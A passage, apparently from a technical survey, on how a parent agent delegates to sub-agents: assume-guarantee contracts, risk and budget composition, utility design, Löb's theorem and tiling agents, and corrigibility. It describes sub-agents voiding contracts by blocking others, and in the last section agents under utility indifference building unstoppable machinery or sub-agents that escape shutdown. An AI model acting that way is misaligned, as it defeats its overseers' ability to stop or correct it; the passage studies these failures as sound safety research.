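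The same can happen when a sub-agent does nothing. In another of Bloem and colleagues' examples, a system must grant every request at the next step. The contract assumes that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before the system grants it. The system can keep this contract by never granting anything. After the first request, the user must then break the assumption, either by waiting forever, so that requests stop coming, or by asking again too soon.

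A timing rule like the one for circular promises prevents this. The system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the user keeps the safety assumptions. If the system ignores the first request, it has broken its guarantee by the next step, before the user has broken anything. But if the system only has to grant each request *eventually*, there is no moment at which it has failed, so it can again avoid its duty by doing nothing.

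Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found such strategies in the output of Slugs, a standard synthesis tool. In their example, two robots share a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. Robot 1 must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, assuming that robot 2 keeps visiting the lower left and upper right ones. The robots can't occupy the same cell, and robot 2 moves first in each round.

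Robot 1 could do its job by waiting for robot 2 to pass. In the strategy from Slugs, it waits until robot 2 has gone up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. Robot 2 can never visit that corner again, so robot 1's assumption fails, and it no longer has to visit its own corners. Robot 1 therefore keeps its contract even though both robots stop doing anything useful.

Bloem and colleagues trace the problem to how synthesis methods rank the possible outcomes. The table gives their scores for three approaches, and only the order within each column matters.

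| Outcome | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption and guarantee both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the guarantee holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumption holds | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The blocked maze belongs in the last row. It gets full marks under the standard ranking and the lowest mark under the cooperative one.

### Strategies that leave others room

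A simple precaution is to check that the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the sub-agent does. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. The maze contract would fail it because robot 1 can always block the passage, even though the robot could also do its job without blocking anyone.

The parent could instead plan both robots' moves together, but the plan for robot 1 might then work only with that exact plan for robot 2. *Assume-guarantee synthesis*, a method by Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger, looks for two strategies that work together and that each still work if the other agent switches to a different strategy meeting that agent's specification. In Bloem and colleagues' example, agent 1 must keep sending pulses, but never two in a row, and agent 2 must repeat each pulse one step later. If agent 1 sends a pulse every third step, agent 2 could send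 its pulses on a matching fixed schedule, but this would fail if agent 1 changed its rhythm. An agent 2 that watches for each pulse and then copies it works with any agent 1 that meets its specification.

This flexibility can rule out combinations that would have worked. Suppose agent 2 must also never go two steps in a row without a pulse. The two agents could meet this requirement if agent 1 sent a pulse every second step. But agent 1's specification allows longer gaps, so the method finds no solution.

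Majumdar and colleagues keep the original contract and add a condition they call *non-conflictingness*. At every point, the other agents must still have some way to continue that satisfies the assumption. In the maze, robot 1 may make robot 2 wait but may not block it permanently. Their algorithm finds a strategy that meets both the contract and this condition whenever one exists.

In a comparison with the new algorithm on mazes of different sizes, the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy every time. In a maze of three columns and 20 rows, it took 21 seconds and produced a strategy with 64 states, while the new algorithm took 201 seconds and produced one with 5,799 states. The difference arises partly because blocking is easier than cooperating. When robot 2 could move two cells at a time and jump over robot 1, so that it could not be blocked, the standard algorithm took 37 seconds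 and produced a strategy with 3,926 states, while the new one took 163 seconds and produced one with 6,000 states.

Non-conflictingness assumes that the other agents can use whatever options a strategy leaves them. Suppose robot 2 has to recharge in the lower left corner before it can go to the upper right one. Robot 1's strategy may leave only the upper right corner reachable when robot 2 needs to recharge, so robot 2 cannot recharge and never reaches the upper right. The strategy still counts as non-conflicting because the model omits the battery.

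A later refinement can also break non-conflictingness, which requires certain continuations to remain possible. Like some forms of secrecy, it is not subset-closed, so removing behaviours can violate it. Majumdar and colleagues give an example in which the other agent can always reach its goal until every behaviour is removed except one that circles without reaching it. The alternating check would catch this if the removed choices belonged to the other agent.

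Contract tools can still produce contracts with this loophole. The 2026 extension of Pacti by Narter and colleagues accepts any implementation that satisfies "if A, then G". The contract in their emergency-braking example assumes that the road repeatedly becomes clear and guarantees that the supervisor repeatedly commands the vehicle to move. An obstacle within 10 metres counts as urgent, so if the vehicle stops nine metres behind a parked car, the road never becomes clear and the supervisor no longer has to command the vehicle to move.

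The parent can close a particular loophole with an explicit clause, such as a limit on how long robot 1 may stay in the other robot's corner. Because the limit is a safety property, every later refinement preserves it. But the parent has to think of the clause and check that the stricter contract is still realizable.

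## Objectives measured in probability, cost or utility

A refinement check either passes or fails, but many objectives are quantitative, such as a 95% chance of success, a total cost or a score to maximize. To delegate such an objective, the parent has to know how the sub-agents' probabilities, costs or scores combine.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a task has ten subtasks, all of which must succeed, and each fails at most 1% of the time. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so the whole task fails at most 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten subtasks succeed with probability at least 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so the whole task fails at most about 9.6% of the time.

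The union bound holds however the failures are related. If each of ten subtasks fails exactly 1% of the time, the whole task fails 10% of the time when no two ever fail together, but only 1% of the time when all ten always fail together, perhaps because they share a supplier.

Multiplying the success rates is valid if the failures are independent, but a weaker condition is enough. Each subtask must succeed at least 99% of the time from *every* state that the earlier subtasks may produce. Then at least 99% of the runs that complete one subtask also complete the next.

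The union bound and multiplication give similar answers when the risks are small. For a 95% chance that all ten subtasks succeed, the parent can allow each a failure rate of 0.5% by the union bound or 0.51% by multiplication. For five subtasks that each fail up to 20% of the time, multiplication gives an upper limit of 67% on the overall failure rate, while the union bound gives a trivial limit of 100%.

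Both methods give wrong results if the failure rates were measured under conditions different from those in actual use. Suppose a sub-agent can start from either of two states, and succeeds every time from one but only 90% of the time from the other. A test that uses both states equally often will show a 95% success rate. If the previous sub-agent always finishes in the harder state, the true rate is 90%.

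### From an overall target to subtask requirements

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) applies the multiplication rule to sub-agents that learn by trial and error. Each sub-agent has a set of entry conditions from which it may start, a set of exit conditions in which it should finish, and a time limit. Its contract assumes that the sub-agent starts from an entry condition, and guarantees that from each one it will reach an exit condition in time with a probability of at least p.

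The method has four steps:

1. The program builds a high-level model whose states are the handover points between sub-agents. At each point, the parent chooses which sub-agent to run next. With probability p the task moves on to the next handover point, and otherwise the whole task fails.
2. It looks for the smallest set of required probabilities for which some plan reaches the goal with the parent's target probability. Sub-agents outside the plan need no training.
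3. It trains the sub-agent that is furthest below its requirement, then runs it 300 times to estimate its success rate.
4. It recomputes the plan and the requirements from the new estimates. If a sub-agent has used up its training budget, the program treats its latest success rate as the most it can achieve. It stops when a plan meets the target or when no plan can.

Neary and colleagues prove that if every sub-agent meets its requirement, the real probability of success is at least as high as the model's. The proof is by induction on the subtasks along a path through the model. Suppose the probability of completing the first k subtasks is at least the product of their required probabilities. The next sub-agent may then start from any probability distribution over its entry conditions. It succeeds with probability at least p from each of them, so it also does so from any distribution over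 them, and the probability of completing k + 1 subtasks is at least the previous product times p. The proof doesn't assume that failures are independent.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated labyrinth, where a robot had to reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.95. Each action had a 10% chance of going wrong, and touching lava ended the attempt. The shortest route led through rooms with lava and needed four sub-agents. At one point in training, these had to succeed with probabilities of 0.97, 0.97, 1.0 and 1.0. One of the first two reached only 0.88 before its training budget ran out. The program then switched to a longer route without lava, which needed five sub-agents with a success rate of 0.99 each (0.99⁵ = 0.951). All five reached that rate, and the whole system met its target.

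In another version, the robot received only images of its immediate surroundings. The same sub-agent reached 0.94, and the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route. The program again changed the route, this time for a predicted shortfall of only four percentage points.

In the original labyrinth, the method needed fewer than two million training steps, while a single agent learning the whole task needed about 30 million. In a version with a rolling ball and simulated physics, the method took 450,000 steps, and a single agent still failed after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, because the entry and exit conditions gave their system information that the single agent lacked.

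The contracts also let the researchers reuse trained sub-agents. They built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and trained on them in turn. By the fourth, the existing sub-agents could cover a whole route. Before running the robot there, the researchers used the model to predict that these sub-agents would meet the 0.95 target.

These predictions are only as accurate as the estimated success rates. The theorem requires a lower limit on the success rate that holds from every entry condition, but the 300 test runs started from randomly chosen ones, so they measured an average. The estimates also have sampling error. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, suggests allowing for this error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed rate is likely to be from the true one. With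 300 runs and 95% confidence, the true rate could be as much as 0.07 below the observed one.

For a sub-agent with no failures in 300 runs, the zero-failure formula used for the warehouse robot gives a better lower limit on the true success rate, 0.990. But the longer route relies on five such limits at once. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the union bound allows up to a 25% chance that at least one is wrong. Raising the confidence in each limit to 99% reduces this to 5%, but lowers each limit to 0.985 and their product to 0.926, which is below the 0.95 target. A joint calculation shows that five perfect scores are enough to establish the target. If the product of the five true success rates is q, the chance of no failure in 300 independent runs of each sub-agent is q³⁰⁰, so the zero-failure formula applies to the product itself and gives it a lower limit of 0.990 with 95% confidence.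 The test runs must still start from the same mix of conditions as the real ones.

### Dividing a budget

Costs are simpler to combine because they add up. If each sub-agent stays within its allowance, and the allowances sum to no more than the parent's budget, the total cost is within the budget however the sub-agents' costs are related. The same holds if a sub-agent divides its allowance among sub-agents of its own. Average costs also add up, but even when the average total is within its limit, the total on a particular day can be much higher.

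Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, apply this rule to AI agents. They describe a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition. Ye and Tan's contracts specify an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and termination conditions. Their *conservation law* requires that, for each resource, the allowances a parent gives its sub-agents add up to no more than its own.

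They also propose holding 10 to 15% of the budget in reserve and adding to the reserve whatever sub-agents leave unused. Suppose a parent has 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), reserves 10,000 and gives three sub-agents 30,000 each. If one finishes after using 20,000, the reserve grows to 20,000, which the parent can give to a sub-agent that needs more. This wastes less of the budget than fixed shares do.

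A monitor usually can't enforce such a limit exactly, because the number of tokens a model call uses is available only after the call ends. If the limit is b tokens and one call can use up to m, a monitor that blocks calls only once usage reaches b may let usage rise to almost b + m. To enforce the limit strictly, the monitor must block any call that would start with fewer than m tokens left.

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models. In one experiment, a coding agent and a reviewing agent worked through 70 programming problems. With a contract, they had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision per problem, and their prompts included how much they had used. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no token limit.

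| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Token use fell by 90%, and its variance fell by a factor of 525. Since the average under contract was far below 50,000 tokens, much of the saving probably came from the prompts and the limit on rounds. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

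In another experiment, three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation law, even though in one trial an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. This overrun did not violate the law because the law limits the allowances, which the parent sets in advance, and not the tokens the agents use. If the allowances had summed to 100,000 and the other two agents had used theirs in full, total use would have been 116,000.

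Staying within a resource budget is also no evidence that the work served the parent's goal, since an agent that does nothing uses no resources. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning used fewer resources but solved 70%, compared with 86% for agents with 90 seconds and a moderate amount of reasoning.

Ye and Tan's contracts state success criteria separately and give each one a weight. The agent succeeds if the total weight of the criteria it meets reaches a threshold. With four equally weighted criteria and a threshold of 75%, the agent can fail any one of them and still succeed. A condition that must always hold, such as "do not publish private data", therefore belongs among the constraints rather than in the weighted score.

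### Giving sub-agents the right utility

A *utility* is a number that says how good an outcome is. The parent may have a utility G for the whole task and give each sub-agent a private utility to maximise. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call the private utilities *factored* if any change in one sub-agent's choices raises its private utility exactly when it raises G. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, write this condition as

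gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′),

for any histories z and z′ that start from states differing only in sub-agent i.

Making the private utilities add up to G isn't enough. In Wolpert and Tumer's traffic example, six travellers can take either of two routes between the same towns. Each route has a narrow road, where each traveller's cost is 10x when x people use it, and a wide road, where it is 50 + x. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. With three travellers on each route, each traveller's total cost is 30 + 53 = 83.

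The authorities then build a link that lets travellers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The link costs 10 + x. The table shows what happens if one traveller switches to it.

| | Stays on the old route | Takes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's own cost | 83 | 81 |
| Total cost for all six | 498 | 524 |
| Total cost if this traveller stayed at home | 393 | 393 |
| Cost this traveller adds | 105 | 131 |

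Switching saves the traveller 2 but adds 28 to the others' costs, so private utilities based on each traveller's own cost are not factored, even though these costs sum to the total. If everyone keeps choosing the route with the lowest cost to themselves, two travellers end up on each of the three routes, and each traveller's cost is 92. This is *Braess' paradox*, in which a new road makes everyone's journey worse.

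The last row of the table gives a private cost that is factored. Wolpert and Tumer's *wonderful life utility* is G minus the value G would have if the sub-agent's contribution were removed and nothing else changed. The sub-agent can't affect the second term, so any change in its choices changes its private utility and G by the same amount. Under this rule, taking the link would raise the traveller's private cost by 26, so the traveller would stay on the old route.

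Giving every sub-agent G itself also satisfies the condition, but then each has trouble learning which changes in G it caused. Wolpert and colleagues tested this in a simulation where 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, which peaks at x = 6. In a typical result after 2,000 weeks, the average group reward was 13.05 with the wonderful life utility, 6.01 when each agent received the group's total, and 3.25 when visitors divided their night's reward equally. Agents that received the group's total eventually found the best arrangement, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the wonderful life utility.

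Under that arrangement, six agents went to the bar on each of six nights and the other 132 went on the remaining night. The crowded night was worth almost nothing, but the group's total didn't depend on how evenly the agents shared it.

Even with factored utilities, sub-agents can settle on a poor result, because the condition covers only one sub-agent's changes at a time. Suppose two sub-agents must each choose a file format. The parent gets 5 if both choose format A, 10 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If both use A, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so the parent would have to get them to switch together.

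There is also a limit on how easy the private utilities can be to learn. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, they generally cannot be factored if each depends only on its own agent's actions.

### When every part is optimal and the whole is not

A parent can also lose value when its sub-agents work one after another and each does its own subtask as well as possible. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room. Every move costs 1. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts three moves from the lower door and five from the upper one.

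| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from door to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Upper | 5 | 2 | 7 |

A sub-agent told to leave the room in as few moves as possible takes the lower door, and a second sub-agent then takes the shortest path from there to the goal. Each solves its own subtask optimally, but together they need nine moves when seven would have been enough.

Dietterich calls such a solution *recursively optimal*, meaning that each subtask's solution is the best one given how the subtasks below it work. A *hierarchically optimal* solution, which here uses the upper door, is the best overall result possible with the parent's division of the task. The parent can get this result by giving the first sub-agent a penalty of 2 for leaving by the upper door and 6 for leaving by the lower one. That sub-agent then compares 5 + 2 with 3 + 6 and chooses the upper door.

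The right charges can be hard to find because they depend on the rest of the task. Thomas Dean and Shieh-Hong Lin proposed guessing them, solving the subtasks, updating the charges from the result and repeating. They proved that this leads to a hierarchically optimal solution, but Dietterich points out that it isn't always faster than solving the whole problem directly. The parent can also give the sub-agent more information. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a designer can restore hierarchical optimality for a chosen subtask by giving its sub-agent the relevant features of the situation, such as where the goal is.

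Dietterich still aims for recursive optimality because each subtask's solution then doesn't depend on its context. A sub-agent that leaves by the nearest door still works when the goal moves, but one that has learned exit penalties for a particular goal would need new ones. The conflict also disappears if the subtask has only one end state, because the rest of the task then starts from the same place whichever path the sub-agent takes.

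A badly chosen subtask can keep the whole task from finishing. Suppose the second sub-agent's subtask counts as complete if the robot reaches the goal *or* leaves the right-hand room. From most positions a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left-hand room. The first sub-agent sends it out again, and the cycle repeats forever, even though both sub-agents complete their subtasks every time by the shortest path. The parent can fix this by counting the second subtask as complete only when the robot reaches the goal.

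### When not everything can be satisfied

Sometimes the parent's requirements conflict, and the sub-agents have to decide which to meet only partly. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2024) extends contracts to this case using LTL[F], a temporal logic in which a behaviour gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of passing or failing.

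In their example, vehicles 1 and 2 carry goods to a construction site, and vehicle 3 films it. After every call from the site, vehicle 3 and at least one goods vehicle must arrive within two time steps. This shared requirement makes up half of the total score, and each vehicle's own requirements make up a sixth. A goods vehicle loses half its own score if it ever travels in bad weather, and all of it if it doesn't keep returning to base to stay there for two steps in a row.

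If the weather is always bad and calls never stop, the best possible total is 5/6. The goods vehicles can achieve this by sharing the calls, so that each gets half its own score. They can also achieve it if one answers every call and gets nothing, while the other stays at base and gets its full score. The vehicles need to agree on one arrangement, because if each leaves the calls to the other, neither answers them.

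Dewes and Dimitrova's contract therefore has two parts. The first lists, for each total that may be achievable, the permitted ways to divide the score between the shared requirement and the individual ones. The second contains assumptions and guarantees that coordinate the vehicles' actions, such as a rule that vehicles 1 and 2 take turns. If the other vehicles' actions allow one of the permitted divisions, a vehicle must do its part. If they don't, it only has to maximize its own score. If its assumption fails, it has no obligations.

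They prove that if every agent keeps such a contract, the system gets the highest total possible for the calls and weather that occurred. This standard is demanding because it compares the system with the best response to the whole sequence of events, including events that had not yet happened when the agents acted. As with the order for exactly the right number of dinners, there may be no system that can meet it.

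They also prove that every system that meets the standard satisfies some contract of this kind. But the contract in their proof prescribes exactly what each agent does, so the result doesn't guarantee the sub-agents any freedom.

Their program checked the vehicle example in 329 seconds by examining each agent against its contract. A check of the complete system hadn't finished after 30 minutes. The contract method was faster for three of the six systems they tested, and checking the complete system was faster for the other three, which were simpler. The method requires cooperative agents that can see one another's outputs, and the shared requirement has to be a safety property.

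When the parent asks for the best possible score, relaxing one sub-agent's requirements can mean that the others need new contracts, whereas an implementation that meets a constraint will still meet it after the parent relaxes it. Suppose the weather is bad all day and the site calls once. The total is 11/12 whichever goods vehicle goes, so a contract that sends vehicle 2 is as good as any. If the parent then removes the penalty on vehicle 1 for travelling in bad weather, sending vehicle 1 would give a total of 1, but the old contract still sends vehicle 2 and gets 11/12.

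## Trusting a sub-agent that reasons for itself

A parent often delegates because the sub-agent can find plans that the parent can't. For example, a company that hires a skilled negotiator doesn't know in advance what the negotiator will offer. A contract can still limit the result, but someone has to show that the sub-agent will keep to the contract. If the sub-agent chooses each action by reasoning, the parent needs grounds to trust that reasoning, even when it leads to actions the parent never considered.

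This is part of what Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, formalized one version of the problem. They looked for agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which would approve further agents, and so on. They called these *tiling* agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The same question arises when an agent rewrites its own program, since the rewritten agent is a kind of successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also required that an agent be able to approve its successor without predicting what the successor will do, a condition they named the *Vingean principle*.

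### Why a theory can't vouch for itself

Suppose a parent acts only when a theory T proves that the action will achieve its goal. T is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference that includes ordinary arithmetic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the simplest case, in which the parent builds an assistant that searches for proofs in T. The assistant reports that it has proved A, the statement that would permit the parent to act.

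The parent knows that the assistant uses T and makes no mistakes. From this, the parent can conclude only that T proves A. To conclude A itself, it also needs the statement "if T proves A, then A is true".

*Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that T can prove this statement only if T also proves A. The parent can therefore rely on the assistant's report only when its own theory already proves A. If T proved the statement for every A, including "0 = 1", it would prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T can't prove that everything it proves is true.

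Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof. Here □A means "T proves A". The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ: "if T proves this sentence, then A". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in arithmetic. The proof also needs three facts. First, if T proves X, it also proves □X, because the proof can be checked within T. Second, T can prove the first fact, which gives □X → □□X. Third, T can prove that proofs combine, so □(X → Y) and □X give □Y.

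1. By the construction of ψ, T proves ψ → (□ψ → A).
2. T can check that proof and combine it with others, so T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □A).
3. T also proves □ψ → □□ψ, and so it proves □ψ → □A.
4. Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T proves □ψ → A.
5. This is exactly what ψ states, so T proves ψ.
6. T therefore proves □ψ and, by step 4, it proves A.

The parent can avoid the obstacle by asking the sub-agent for the proof and checking every line. This fails if the proof is too long to write out, which can happen even when a short proof shows that the long one exists. It also fails if the sub-agent is to act independently, because the parent then has to approve all of its future actions before there are any proofs to check.

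### Escapes and their prices

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₃ can approve a sub-agent that reasons in T₂, which can approve one that reasons in T₁. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and an agent that reasons in T₀ can't approve another that also reasons in T₀. A chain of contract refinements doesn't weaken in this way, because each link has its own proof about a particular contract. To trust a sub-agent that reasons for itself, the parent needs a general statement about everything the sub-agent might prove.

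Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents whose proving power never falls below a chosen level. One, *parametric polymorphism*, replaces the fixed level with a number κ. Each agent trusts its successor at one level lower, but no agent can tell that it has reached the bottom, because κ is never specified. Weaver calls the constructions clever but "nonstandard", and thinks their being nonstandard is probably unavoidable.

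Weaver's own proposal replaces truth with *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Weaver adds this notion to T, and the enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the system has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". The parent changes its rule for acting so that it can take an action based on "A is assertible" whenever it could take that action based on A.

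The parent can now act on the assistant's report. A simpler rule that accepts "T proves A" as permission would also have worked here, but it doesn't cover every case. For example, T might prove "either A is true or T proves A" without proving either half, and Weaver's rule would still let the parent act.

Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true statements about arithmetic, the enlarged system never proves that a false statement is assertible. Consistent axioms alone don't guarantee this. Adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to ordinary arithmetic gives a consistent system, by Gödel's work, but Weaver's enlarged version of that system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. So the parent's safety depends on a judgement that its axioms are true, and that judgement must come from outside T.

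Letting the sub-agent act is harder. In Weaver's solution, the first agent may act if it can prove that the action makes a certain statement true. The statement is "the goal will be achieved," preceded by κ₁ repetitions of "it is assertible that." The second agent needs κ₂ repetitions, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. When the first agent reasons about the second agent's permission, it adds one repetition, which gives it the κ₁ repetitions it needs to activate the second agent. The same step works for a third agent and a fourth.

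Ordinary whole numbers can't go down by one forever, so κ₁, κ₂ and the rest can't all be ordinary numbers. But any finite part of the sequence can consist of them if it starts high enough, so the requirements don't contradict one another. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

An endless sequence of agents creates another danger, because nothing in Weaver's derivation requires the second agent to do the work itself. It could activate a third agent, which could activate a fourth, and each would have permission even though none ever achieved the goal. Researchers call this the *procrastination paradox*. A deadline would help, as with the two conference bookings that each waited for the other. If each generation takes some minimum time, only finitely many can act before the deadline, and ordinary numbers are enough to count them.

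The parent can also rely on what it knows about its environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can tile if they can prove certain simple properties of their environment. One suitable environment is a causal graph with a particular structure, where the graph is a diagram of which variables influence which.

Ahrenbach changes the logic of knowledge instead. Step 3 of Löb's proof uses *positive introspection*, the principle that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief contain this principle and become inconsistent if agents can consider sentences about themselves. Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics omit this principle, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it.

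This doesn't help the parent that acts on proofs in T. Checking a proof is mechanical, so any theory with enough arithmetic satisfies □X → □□X regardless of what its designer wants.

The repair also appears to fail for knowledge in general. Ahrenbach's logics keep the principles that whatever an agent knows is true and that an agent knows every theorem of the logic. These lead to a contradiction for the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, which is now a theorem, so the agent does know it. This argument is a version of the knower paradox and doesn't use positive introspection. It doesn't apply to belief, because beliefs can be false.

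### Trust based on expected utility

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle it creates doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They therefore study agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, one decision-maker *trusts* another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties trusts its own later decisions.

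Many agents fail this test, as a thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging* illustrates. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10. A parent that sends a sub-agent to play would want it to pay, but a sub-agent that considers only its present situation will refuse, so the parent would prefer to reprogram it.

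*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. An agent using it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for two versions of the theory.

In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to everything it might observe. The theorem assumes that the world is *fair*, meaning that utility depends on what the agent does and not on how its program arrives at it. The agent can then achieve anything it could by rewriting itself just by acting as the rewritten agent would, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every action, so the agent has no later decision to trust.

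In the other version, the agent works out each response when it needs it, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability p to its other choice being red, then red is worth 5p and green is worth 10(1 − p), so it presses red whenever p is above two thirds. It would gain by forcing itself to press green.

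The main theorem therefore has to exclude such cases. It makes five assumptions:

- A self-modification fixes one later response and can't trigger further modifications.
- Fixing a response in advance is worth exactly as much as making the same response freely.
- The agent knows the rule by which it will choose later, but need not know what it will choose.
- The agent is certain that choosing the later response separately gives the same result as planning both responses together.
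- The agent expects at least as much from "I will make the best choice" as it would from the best choice if someone named it.

Suppose the agent considers fixing a later response in advance. This can't be worth more than the best combination of a present action and a later response. By the fifth assumption, waiting and then choosing a best response is worth at least as much as that combination. By the third and fourth, the agent will make that choice anyway by following its usual rule, so it gains nothing by fixing the response in advance.

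Much of the argument depends on the fifth assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They say it comes close to violating the Vingean principle, because the agent's estimates must be as good as if it had already found the move.

This requirement looks harmless in ordinary probability theory because the theory assumes *logical omniscience*, which means that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent could work out what its sub-agent will decide from the sub-agent's program and inputs. A parent usually delegates because it can't do that calculation, so it is uncertain about the results of reasoning it hasn't done. The theorem doesn't show that a parent in this position can trust any sub-agent.

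Demski and colleagues hope to build on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem because an updateless agent acts on what it would have wanted at the start. It is also unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking. They suggest further conditions that might lead to a theorem, but describe even their existing results as mathematical sketches.

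The results also cover only an agent and its own later decisions, which share a utility function and initial beliefs, whereas a parent and a sub-agent may share neither.

### Handing on the willingness to be shut down

Even if a parent can trust a sub-agent to reason well, the sub-agent also needs the right goal. Some goals give an agent no reason to pass on to other agents the limits it accepts for itself.

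Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. They study a small version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent should stop when somebody presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the pressing of it. It should build sub-agents and successors only if these also obey shutdown commands. Within these limits, it should pursue its normal goal. Without the condition on sub-agents, an agent could shut itself down when told to while the sub-agents it had built kept running.

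They then test a method called *utility indifference*, which Armstrong developed. The agent has a normal utility U_N and a shutdown utility U_S, which rewards stopping safely. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a compensation that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The compensation makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button, so the agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. But the compensation also removes any reason to prepare for a shutdown. In one of their examples, the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machinery respond to the button reduces normal utility by 1 unit, and machinery that keeps running during a shutdown does 1,000 units of damage.

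| | Machinery that can stop | Machinery that can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The agent builds machinery that can't stop, because the compensation cancels the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how large the damage.

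Soares and colleagues think the obvious repair, a penalty for building sub-agents that ignore the shutdown button, is generally unsatisfactory because the agent still has a reason to look for something that does the same job without meeting the definition of a sub-agent. They also doubt that an agent should preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what that takes, since it might then use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it could still stop. They leave open how much it should give up to preserve that behaviour.

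*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that a different design meets the condition on sub-agents. The agent has an incentive to protect the reward function that contains its shutdown behaviour, so its successors should inherit it. For sub-agents that work on smaller parts of the task, the paper argues only that all likely agents with this design would have an incentive not to make them unstoppable. An agent can also satisfy every condition on the list and still do some lobbying for other reasons.

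### Inheritance by construction

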